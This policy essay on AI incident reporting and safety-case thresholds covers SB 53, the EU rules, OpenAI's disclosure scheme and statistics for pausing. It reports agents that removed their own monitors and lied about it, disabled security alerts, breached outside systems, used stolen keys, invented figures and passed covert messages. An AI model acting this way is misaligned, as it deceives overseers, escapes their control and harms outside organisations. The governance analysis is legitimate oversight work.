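Independent review was the weakest part of the restart. OpenAI published its account three weeks after the restart, so outsiders could not object beforehand. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for some of the repairs, though this doesn't show that the restart was unsafe.

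The company's later arrangements improve on this a little. By November, it required both the training-run documentation that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for and a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. But the company says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and no outside party has to agree to them.

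The evidence behind the restart is already dated, because OpenAI relied partly on its monitors and has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some monitors in tests. In its proposals for common standards, the company says that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, and it wants the criteria for passing the first capability limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. By that reasoning, OpenAI should repeat the October tests with GPT-6.2 Astra as the attacker, and pause again if the monitors don't catch its attacks well enough.

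## Reporting to authorities and the public

A developer can flag a doubt, re-review its safety case and pause the system without telling anyone outside the company. Most AI laws require a formal report when a system has caused harm or done something alarming, but few require one when a developer finds that its reasons for trusting the system were wrong.

### What developers have to report

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
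|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours from discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
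| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier model | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from learning of the incident | A yearly report by the office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days from becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Nothing required | Set by each member state |
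| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving one of the most advanced general-purpose models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days from learning that the model was involved | Nothing required | None under the Code; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, groups it with the California and New York laws as common safeguards that other states should adopt. Article 73 will matter little until the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

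California requires little information in the first report. According to the statute on CounselStack, the state's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so it can file before finishing its investigation. Members of the public can file reports too. California exempts developers' reports from its public records law. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly summary.

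The Code of Practice sets its deadlines by type of harm:

- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A developer gets twice as long to report a death as a hacked server, presumably because an attack or a power cut may still be spreading, so the authorities can do more if they hear about it quickly. After the first report, the developer must update the authorities at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

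When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how many days it allows. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after the attack ended, on 20 July, and the Code's five days would run from 20 July. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53's 15 days run from the incident, but under the statute they run from its discovery.

### When nobody has been hurt

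SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk coming true. The Assembly's analysis puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

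It is not clear that California's law required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, the most notorious AI incident of 2026. Nobody died, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting is deception that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says that OpenAI's agent tried to hide its actions, but a company could dispute at length whether this showed such a risk.

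A case from October fits the definition better. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI said it did not know whether its agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. That uncertainty is a good reason to doubt a safety case that relies on the monitor, but it also gives the company a reason not to report under SB 53, because it can say that the incident has not demonstrated anything yet.

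The European rules have a similar gap. OpenAI's agents also wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. OpenAI treated this as misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend) rather than as a security incident, and did not tell the public at the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters finding that the company's leaders had known for weeks. It also points out that the incident does not fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories of serious incident.

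Besides incident reports, the Code requires developers to update a Model Report whose justification has been materially undermined. Of the duties discussed here, only this one is clearly triggered by a flaw in the safety argument. It is slow, because the developer has five business days to give the AI Office the update, counted from when the update is finished. Developers write Model Reports for models they put on the EU market, so a research model that never leaves the company may not have one.

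The table below applies these rules to three borderline situations, along with OpenAI's own disclosure scheme.

| Situation | California incident report | EU Code incident report | EU Model Report update | OpenAI's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fill a disused wiki with posts, and nobody suffers | Only if they deceived the developer and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | No | If it materially undermines the justification | Yes |
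| A test shows that the monitor misses half of all planted attacks | No | No | Very likely | Only if the model also misbehaved |
| The testers attacked an old sandbox, and no agent has escaped | No | No | If the gap is material | No |

An American reactor operator has to report within eight hours any unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety, even if the plant is running normally. No AI developer has an equivalent duty for the last two rows of the table.

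California requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. If a re-review of the coding agent changed such an assessment, the state would eventually learn of the change. But a developer that found a serious gap on the first day of the quarter could wait until the last day to report it.

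### OpenAI's disclosure scheme

OpenAI announced a voluntary reporting scheme on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company admits that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often saved up several cases for one report or put them in the next model's system card.

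Any employee can now flag a suspected case of misalignment. The safety and alignment teams investigate what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. They put each case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
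| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving third parties | No fixed limit |

The scheme covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, in development as well as in use. Hürriyet Daily News reports that a case need not have caused harm or be part of a pattern. This improves on the laws, and OpenAI would have had to consider the wiki posts under the scheme. Employees who want a case disclosed can go to senior leaders if the reviewers overrule them, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

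The deadlines are weakest for the most serious cases. OpenAI says that the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slowest track, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that this track has no fixed timetable. Complex investigations take longer, but a company can report that something has happened long before it can explain why. OpenAI says that it may issue an initial notice, and it could commit to a deadline for doing so.

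OpenAI seems to be keeping to the timetable so far. On 3 October, an agent switched off alerts meant for the security team, and on 6 October a different agent, the GPT-6 Astra agent, removed its monitor. OpenAI published both cases on 20 October, 12 and 10 business days after the respective events. But two cases are limited evidence, and the company decides which cases to publish.

The scheme also covers only how models behave, so it misses flaws in the safety case that involve no misbehaviour. For example, an engineer might find that a scoring error inflated the results of every alignment test. That error could matter far more than a model uploading a file it shouldn't have, but it does not fit OpenAI's definition of misalignment because no model misbehaved.

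According to Financial Express, each report is supposed to cover what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the case, how far it investigated, what it thinks the case means, what it still doesn't know and what it will do. Reports would be more useful if they also named the claim in the safety case that the incident calls into question, because readers could then tell whether the incident is a warning or just a curiosity.

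It is sensible to require a company to state how far it investigated. Fortune (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in outside researchers but set the terms of their review itself. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued afterwards. A reader who did not know the scope could easily have mistaken the review for a full account.

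### The first six cases

OpenAI published six reports with the scheme. The dates come from Financial Express, Fried and Sabin, The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

| What the models did | When | Discovered in 2026 | Days from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model put unrelated instructions into 27 of its own work summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages | 18 July 2026 | 9 August | 38 |
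| GPT-5.6 Sol left itself instructions to hide mistakes from users | During training | 9 July | 69 |
| A model used somebody else's exposed API key, a code that gives access to an online service, and then invented the earnings figures it could not find | 15 May 2026 | 25 May | 114 |
| Models uploaded a data file and a photograph to public websites without asking the user | October 2025 and January 2026 | 25 May | 114 |
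| Models in separate training runs exchanged messages through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software store | During training | 25 May | 114 |
| Agents that were told to use only local files shared a workbook through a public website | April 2026 | 16 April | 153 |

The summaries in the first two cases are notes that a model writes during a long task so it can continue later. An instruction hidden in one can influence everything the model does afterwards. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the models often followed their own instructions to hide mistakes.

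OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often such things happen, but it does give a rate for the second case. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring found this behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. This eightfold fall is probably good news, but some of it could be because the newer model hides its mistakes in ways the monitoring doesn't detect. Reports like this would be much more valuable if they always included a rate.

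The Artifactory case has the widest implications for safety cases, although it looks minor. OpenAI says that communication between agents could undermine the assumption that examples in training and evaluation are independent. Suppose a developer ran 3,000 attacks on a sandbox and none succeeded. If the agents were passing each other notes about what to avoid, the developer has much less evidence than 3,000 separate attempts would provide. Any developer whose agents share a software store would want to know about the case.

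It was also a near miss. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents later exploited a previously unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet. If the new scheme had applied in May and OpenAI had given the case a minor investigation, the 12 business days would have ended on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The messages did not reveal the flaw, so a report might not have prevented the attack, but on-call staff could have read the report before the alert of 27 June.

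### The Medicare portal

When a model gains access to another organization's system, a late report also leaves that organization unable to protect itself. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare portal, part of Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. In October the company admitted that its response had not been good enough.

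Depending on the exact dates, OpenAI took between one and three months to discover the access, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Until then, Australian officials had no reason to check what the agent had seen, change any credentials or look for other intrusions.

Deadlines that start at discovery limit only the second delay, between discovery and reporting. If the access counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline would have passed before 10 September even if OpenAI discovered the access on the last day of August. But that report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, while a Californian report would have gone to the state government, and only if the case met the state's narrow definition. None of the duties in the table at the start of this section would specifically have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

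OpenAI supports a rule that would address this. Lehane calls for developers to notify affected parties promptly in writing when their models, during development or evaluation, get around another organisation's security and materially access its protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI published his article on 9 September, the day before it told the Australian government.

No reporting deadline would have shortened the first delay, which depends on how well a developer monitors its agents. The six cases show the same problem. OpenAI took 10 days to discover the use of the exposed API key, 22 days to discover the altered summaries and about seven months to discover the first file upload. A deadline that starts at discovery can even discourage monitoring, because a company that discovers fewer incidents has fewer deadlines to meet.

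### Why report a doubt early

A flaw in one developer's safety case is often present in another's, because developers use similar training methods, similar sandboxes and the same open-source software. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have all disclosed incidents resembling OpenAI's, months after they happened. If one of them had disclosed its incident earlier, the others could have checked their own test environments sooner.

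Early reports also let an authority see patterns that no single developer can. Suppose a fault in a widely used tool lets an agent escape once in every two million sessions, and five developers each run a million sessions a month. (These figures are invented.) Each developer sees an escape about every two months and may well blame a configuration error. An authority that receives all the reports sees 15 escapes in six months, all involving the same tool.

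The usual argument for reporting near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, is that they happen more often than disasters and offer lessons without the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that "could have caused harm", and treats how far a risk must have materialised as a separate choice in designing a reporting system. Existing AI laws mostly require reports only once harm has occurred. The Code of Practice goes a little further by asking developers to include patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses, when they report a serious incident. This helps investigators, but authorities learn of the near misses only after a serious incident.

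A doubt about a safety case can arise before even a near miss has occurred. If developers reported such doubts, the authority would learn, for example, that a common method of testing monitors overstates how well they work, in time for other developers to repeat their tests.

### Why not to report everything

Most doubts turn out to be wrong or unimportant, and a regulator told of every one could receive more than it can read. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that ten developers each raise 20 provisional flags a week, or 10,400 a year in total. If one flag in 20 reveals a gap that is probably material, reporting only those would leave 520 a year, or two per working day, which a small office could read properly. Developers could report the rest as totals, broken down by the type of claim in doubt.

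Reports can also help attackers. A public notice that a certain monitor ignores compressed files shows attackers how to evade it. OpenAI's scheme allows details to be delayed because of security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations, and California must restrict reports on internal use to staff who need to see them. These are sensible precautions, though a government office that holds reports of many unpatched weaknesses would itself be an attractive target. Different readers also need different amounts of detail. The authority needs the full account, other developers need to know what kind of flaw to look for, and the public can be told for now that a doubt exists and what restrictions the developer has imposed.

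Liability is harder to deal with. A written report that a safety case may be wrong is strong evidence for anyone who later sues the company, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody write one. The Next Web reports that after the wiki posts came to light, an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's legal team had discouraged an investigation. There is no public evidence that it did. But every developer has an incentive to discourage such investigations, and it gets stronger if the penalties for reporting a gap are more certain than the penalties for never finding it.

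NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, which lets pilots describe their mistakes to someone other than the regulator that licenses them. NASA removes their names from the reports. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

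AI developers could not rely on anonymity as much as the thousands of airline pilots can, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. People in the field would recognize the company behind a report about 1,200 agents on a message board even if its name were removed. The protection would have to come from the law instead. A legislature could, for instance, bar the regulator from fining a developer over a flaw that the developer reported promptly, while leaving people free to sue over any harm the flaw causes. To stop companies from choosing not to look for flaws, the legislature could also count the reporting deadline from when a competent developer would have noticed the problem. This would lead to some arguments about what a competent developer would notice, but it would give companies a reason to pay for monitoring.

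Employees also need protection, because they often see a flaw before the company admits to it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and keeps employees' reports out of public records. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) offers staff anonymous channels and bans retaliation. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that the policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category and lists gaps in red-teaming among its examples. The policy therefore covers some doubts about evidence that the company's disclosure scheme would miss. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a concern within two business days, give an update within 30 days and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI says it is unclear whether the experts who review these concerns are internal or external.

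An early report is of little use if nobody can investigate it later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers include some information in the report and keep other information for investigators. It emphasises the tools an agent used and its written reasoning, which can help identify causes. When a safety case is in doubt, the developer should also preserve the version it was relying on when the doubt arose, along with the test results behind it. Otherwise, once the developer has revised the case, investigators may be unable to work out what was wrong with the original.

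## Setting the thresholds for an AI developer

Suppose a safety case claims that a monitor catches 95% of serious violations by a company's AI agents. Testers plant 60 new violations, and the monitor catches only 52. The developer has to decide whether that is bad enough to flag, re-review, pause or report. (The figures in this example are invented.)

### From a test result to a re-review

If the claim is true, testers should expect 3 misses in 60 attempts, but they got 8. The chance of exactly *k* misses is C(60, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(60−*k*), where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of 60. Adding these chances for *k* = 8 to 60 gives 0.98%, so a monitor as good as claimed would miss 8 or more attempts in about one test in a hundred.

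A developer might raise a flag when a result at least this bad would occur less than 5% of the time if the safety claim were true, and re-review the system when it would occur less than 1% of the time. The developer can convert these percentages into counts before the test, so that nobody has to do statistics afterwards.

| Misses in 60 | Chance of at least that many if the claim is true | Response |
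|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.9% | None |
| 7 | 3.0% | Flag |
| 8 or more | 0.98% or less | Flag and re-review |

Eight misses just barely trigger both. The 1% is the chance of a result this bad if the claim is true, not the chance that the claim is true. Suppose nine in ten such claims are true, and every false one concerns a monitor that misses 13% of violations. Then about 14% of results this bad would come from monitors as good as claimed, which is a good reason to re-review the case before rewriting it.

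The developer also needs to know how much worse the monitor might be. Eight misses in 60 attempts is a rate of 13%, so at 100 violations a month, expected misses rise from 5 to about 13, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 25. If the rest of the safety case can tolerate up to 10 misses a month, the developer can't yet tell whether the monitor is good enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to test a larger sample when the interval includes the limit. Using 300 attempts instead of 60 would make the interval less than half as wide.

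### Comparing the cost of a pause

Suppose a full pause costs $90 million a month, switching off the agents' internet tools costs $9 million a month and removes 80% of the risk, and serious harm from a missed violation costs $1 billion. Let *p* be the chance that a single missed violation causes serious harm, taking into account the chance that every other safeguard fails too.

With 13 misses a month, the expected harm is 13 × *p* × $1 billion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation for harm from AI misuse, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success.

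The restriction is worth its cost if the harm it prevents exceeds $9 million:

0.8 × 13 × *p* × $1,000 million > $9 million, so *p* > 9/10,400, or about 1 in 1,160

A full pause costs $81 million more than the restriction and removes the remaining 20% of the risk. It is worth the extra if:

0.2 × 13 × *p* × $1,000 million > $81 million, so *p* > 81/2,600, or about 1 in 32

A developer that compared a full pause only with carrying on would set its threshold for pausing at 1 in 144. For any *p* between 1 in 144 and 1 in 32, it would then pause even though the restriction would cost less. The table gives the total monthly cost of each option, including expected harm.

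| *p* | Carry on | Switch off internet tools | Pause fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.1 million | $9 million | $90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 million | $12 million | $90 million |
| 1 in 100 | $130 million | $35 million | $90 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1,300 million | $269 million | $90 million |

### How little anyone knows about *p*

Suppose the system has run for a year with 5 misses a month and no disaster. Sixty harmless misses show, with 95% confidence, only that *p* is below about 1 in 20, so any of the three options could still be right. To show that *p* is below 1 in 1,160, the developer would need about 3,500 misses without a disaster, which would take 22 years at 13 a month.

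Experience at other companies provides a little more evidence about *p*. The Straits Times reports that by October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. None of this activity is publicly known to have caused anything like $1 billion of damage. If each organisation counts as one independent miss, which is a generous assumption, the upper limit on *p* is about 3 in 100. A full pause becomes worthwhile at almost exactly that level. The next model may also be better at causing harm than the models involved in those incidents.

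Estimates of harm are poor even where there are decades of data. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues call their parameters illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to support any number.

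*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. It lists robust decision making as one alternative, which tests each option against many plausible futures instead of a single best guess, although its use for frontier AI is largely untested. In the table above, carrying on could cost up to $1.2 billion more than the best option, the restriction up to $179 million more and a full pause up to about $90 million more. So if the developer knows nothing about *p*, the full pause has the smallest worst-case regret. If the developer can rule out every *p* above 1 in 32, the restriction costs at most about $9 million more than the best option.

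The developer therefore needs to rule out high values of *p*, but doesn't need an exact value. It should start by reading the eight transcripts. If the monitor missed eight agents deleting their own temporary files, *p* is probably tiny. If it missed one agent sending out passwords, the developer should stop the agents while it investigates.

### What the simple comparison leaves out

The comparison doesn't favor a full pause until the risk has reached a level that few people outside the company would accept. With *p* just below 1 in 32, it would still favor running the restricted system, with about an 8% chance of a billion-dollar disaster each month, or roughly one disaster a year.

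One reason is that some harm is irreversible. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a wider safety margin the more consequential and irreversible the harm. It cites the Dutch nuclear rule, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. If the developer applied the same rule, with $100 million as its ordinary scale of harm, it would count a $1 billion disaster as $10 billion. The two lines would then move to about 1 in 11,600 and 1 in 320.

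The people harmed may also gain nothing from the system. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage and counts only its own costs, its thresholds will be about 1 in 116 and 1 in 3. The comparison should therefore include harm to everyone and customers' losses from a pause. Even then, a large enough benefit to customers could justify almost any risk to outsiders.

Other industries avoid this by setting a limit that no benefit can override. Koessler and colleagues describe a common arrangement with two thresholds. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the upper threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the lower is 1 in a million.

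Suppose the AI developer adopts an upper limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of the billion-dollar harm per month. With 13 misses, the unrestricted system exceeds this limit if *p* is above 1 in 13,000. The restricted system, with the equivalent of 2.6 misses, exceeds it if *p* is above 1 in 2,600. The developer would have to pause fully at a *p* about 80 times lower than the cost comparison suggested. The choice of limit therefore matters far more than the exact cost of a pause, and testing can't settle it because it is a judgement about acceptable risk.

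Finally, the comparison treats the decision as one choice for a whole month, when the developer could restrict the system now and decide again later. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *p* is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, and the best single choice at that value is to restrict the system for a month, at an expected cost of $35 million. If staff can find out in three days which value is right, the developer can restrict the system until then and afterwards either lift the restriction or pause fully. The expected cost then falls to about $12 million, so the investigation is worth up to $23 million.

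In this example, the developer should switch off the internet tools at once and give staff three days to rule out a high *p*. If they can't, it should pause fully.

### Whether a report is due

A failed monitor test doesn't count as an incident under California's law or the EU Code of Practice. But if the developer has signed the Code and the model is on the EU market, the developer very likely has to update its Model Report.

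The answer is less clear if only the company's own staff use the agents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers some internal use, for risks from models circumventing oversight. A weak monitor increases those risks, so a developer with similar rules should check whether they apply to its internal use.

The re-review may also uncover an incident that the developer has to report. If the monitor has been missing 13 violations a month, the past six months' logs may contain about 80 of them, not the 30 the safety case implied. Staff should search for them with a better monitor. If they find that an agent broke into another company's server, the developer may have only days to report it, so someone should be ready to file the report before the search begins.

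If they find nothing, the developer should still send the relevant authority a short notice once it judges the gap material.

### Checking more than once

The 5% and 1% limits work for a single test, but if a developer tests its monitor repeatedly, it is more likely to get a bad result by chance. Medical researchers have the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that checking results against an unadjusted 5% limit raised the false-alarm rate above 8% with two checks and to about 11% with four.

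Early results are especially unreliable because the samples are small. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) simulates a trial of two equally good treatments. After 143 patients in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other 29, a large enough gap to pass the usual 5% significance test. By the end of the trial, the same gap of 16 successes could easily have arisen by chance.

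Trial statisticians deal with this by treating the 5% as a budget for the whole trial. For five looks, Ciolino and colleagues compare three ways to spend it:

- **Pocock:** the same limit of about 1.6% at every look.
- **Peto:** a limit of 0.1% at the first four looks and 5% at the last.
- **O'Brien-Fleming:** an extremely strict limit at first, which loosens to about 4% at the last look.

The O'Brien-Fleming approach suits a test that accumulates evidence, because it demands the most when there is least data. *To continue or not to continue*, the plan for a trial of antipsychotic medication, uses it for three looks, with limits of 0.21%, 1.05% and 2.5%. If the AI developer tested its monitor in three batches of 60 and borrowed those limits, it would need the following numbers of misses to conclude that the claim is false:

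| Attempts so far | Misses needed at a fixed 5% limit | Misses needed at the stepped limits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 10 |
| 120 | 11 | 13 |
| 180 | 15 | 16 |

Under the stepped limits, 8 misses in the first batch would not be enough. The developer has to choose the number of looks beforehand, because adding another look after a disappointing result would defeat the purpose of the limits.

When a monitor is in permanent use, its testing has no planned end. Suppose testers plant 60 fresh violations every week and the developer re-reviews the case after any week with 8 or more misses. A monitor as good as claimed would have a 40% chance of causing at least one needless re-review each year. Raising the limit to 10 misses cuts this chance to about 4%, but a monitor that misses 13% of violations would then take nearly four weeks on average to reach the limit, instead of less than two.

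A false alarm in a drug trial can end research on a useful treatment or put a useless one on the market, but for an AI developer it may lead only to a few days of restricted internet access. The developer should therefore keep the low fixed limit for flags and minor restrictions, and save the stricter early limits for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as withdrawing the system.

### Why restarting should take more evidence than stopping

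A developer needs more evidence to restart a system than to stop it, because a good reason to doubt a claim in its safety case is enough to stop it, but restarting it requires a good reason to believe the claim.

Suppose the developer pauses the agents after 8 misses in 60, and restarts them as soon as a new test produces fewer than 8. If nobody has repaired the monitor and it still misses 13%, it has a 44% chance of passing. If the developer allows three attempts, the chance of passing at least one is 83%. If a monitor's true miss rate is close to the limit, random variation in the test results would also make the developer pause and restart the agents repeatedly.

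A stricter rule requires 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 5% of attempts. That takes 59 attempts with no misses, or 124 with at most two. The unrepaired monitor would pass the longer test about four times in a million.

The drawback is that a monitor that misses exactly 5% of violations would also fail the test 95% of the time, even though that rate is good enough for the safety case. One that misses 1% would pass 87% of the time. The developer therefore has to build a better monitor than the case requires, run a much larger test, or rewrite the case so that it relies less on the monitor. This is a real burden, but it seems fair to hold a monitor that has just failed to a higher standard. The testers should also use new violations, since the engineers will have seen the old eight while repairing the monitor.

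### Fixed numbers or expert judgement

The best argument for fixed numbers is that people choose them before they know who will lose money. After a bad test, a developer that wants to keep its agents running can find reasons why 8 misses are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make this argument about motivated reasoning, and add that a threshold links an estimate to an action, so people can't record the estimate and then do nothing.

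Vague wording doesn't provide this protection. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which describes help with biological weapons, as too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Google DeepMind 0% on whether it expresses its risk tolerance in numbers. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' frameworks as of early 2025 and found that none provided for putting probabilities on risks. They want companies to publish a number, even if it is a guess, so that others can challenge it.

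Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, and anyone can repeat the test and compare the result with the acceptable rate. The people measuring the system therefore don't decide what rate is acceptable. But the method measures random failures, not deliberate attacks, so it would provide little evidence about a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

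The best argument for using judgement instead of a fixed rule is that the number of misses may leave out the most important facts. Eight misses that all involve compressed files are worse than eight unrelated ones, because an agent that learns to use compressed files could evade the monitor every time. A fixed rule requires the same response in both cases. It also requires different responses to seven misses and eight, even though one more miss could easily be luck.

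Medical trials have used these statistical limits for decades, but people still make the decision. Ciolino and colleagues describe the limits as guidance for an independent board, which also considers the treatment's benefits and evidence from elsewhere. They cite a trial of an Alzheimer's drug that planned to enrol 1,650 people and stopped after 557 because of serious signs of liver damage. The trial's plan had no formal test for whether the drug was working, but the researchers could still see that the risks outweighed any benefit.

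Koessler and colleagues similarly conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Among other remedies, they suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

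Their caution is right for *p*, which is mostly guesswork, but much less so for the monitor's miss rate, which the developer can measure in an afternoon. Their caution also assumes that the people exercising judgement are reasonably independent, as a trial board usually is but an AI company's executives are not. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding what is safe enough.

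The developer can get most of the benefit of both by letting staff use their own judgement to act early, but not to waive a response. Staff may flag, restrict or pause a system for any specific reason before a measurement reaches its limit. Once it has reached the limit, they may not waive the response unless someone outside the company agrees. This will cause some unnecessary pauses, but as the cost comparison shows, a few days of unnecessary restriction do little harm compared with the harm they might prevent.

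### The four responses in one table

A threshold also needs a default action, or a developer can avoid acting on it by not deciding. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, includes such a default. If a developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting its evaluations that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts further frontier development until it can.

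The table below applies the same idea to doubts about a safety case. The numbers of misses come from the example, and the deadlines are suggestions except where a law or commitment sets one.

| Response | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Default if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional flag | A specific reason to doubt a claim, or a measurement past its limit (7 misses in 60) | Anyone who notices; software for measured limits | Raise it the same day; the owner answers within 3 working days | The doubt goes to re-review |
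| Re-review | The answer could change the decision to run the system, or a measurement passes a stricter limit (8 misses in 60) | The person or committee that accepted the case, using reviewers who did not write it | First checks in 1 day; full answer in 2 weeks, or 30 days with outside reviewers | Restrictions become formal conditions; permission to run lapses if they don't reduce the risk enough |
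| Pause | The risk exceeds the upper limit, or staff can't rule out that it does | On-call staff for urgent alerts; otherwise someone outside the product team | 30 minutes for the most serious alerts; 3 days for other doubts that could involve severe harm | The system stops, and stays off until it passes the stricter restart test |
| Formal report | A law or commitment requires it, or the developer judges a gap material | A named compliance officer, whom the product team can't overrule | The legal deadline; otherwise 5 business days after the gap is judged material | A short first notice goes out, and details follow |

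## Enforcing the thresholds on AI developers

Most AI thresholds are commitments that developers set for themselves, so developers can word them loosely, change them or ignore them. They have the most reason to do so when a pause would be expensive.

### How self-imposed thresholds give way

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%.

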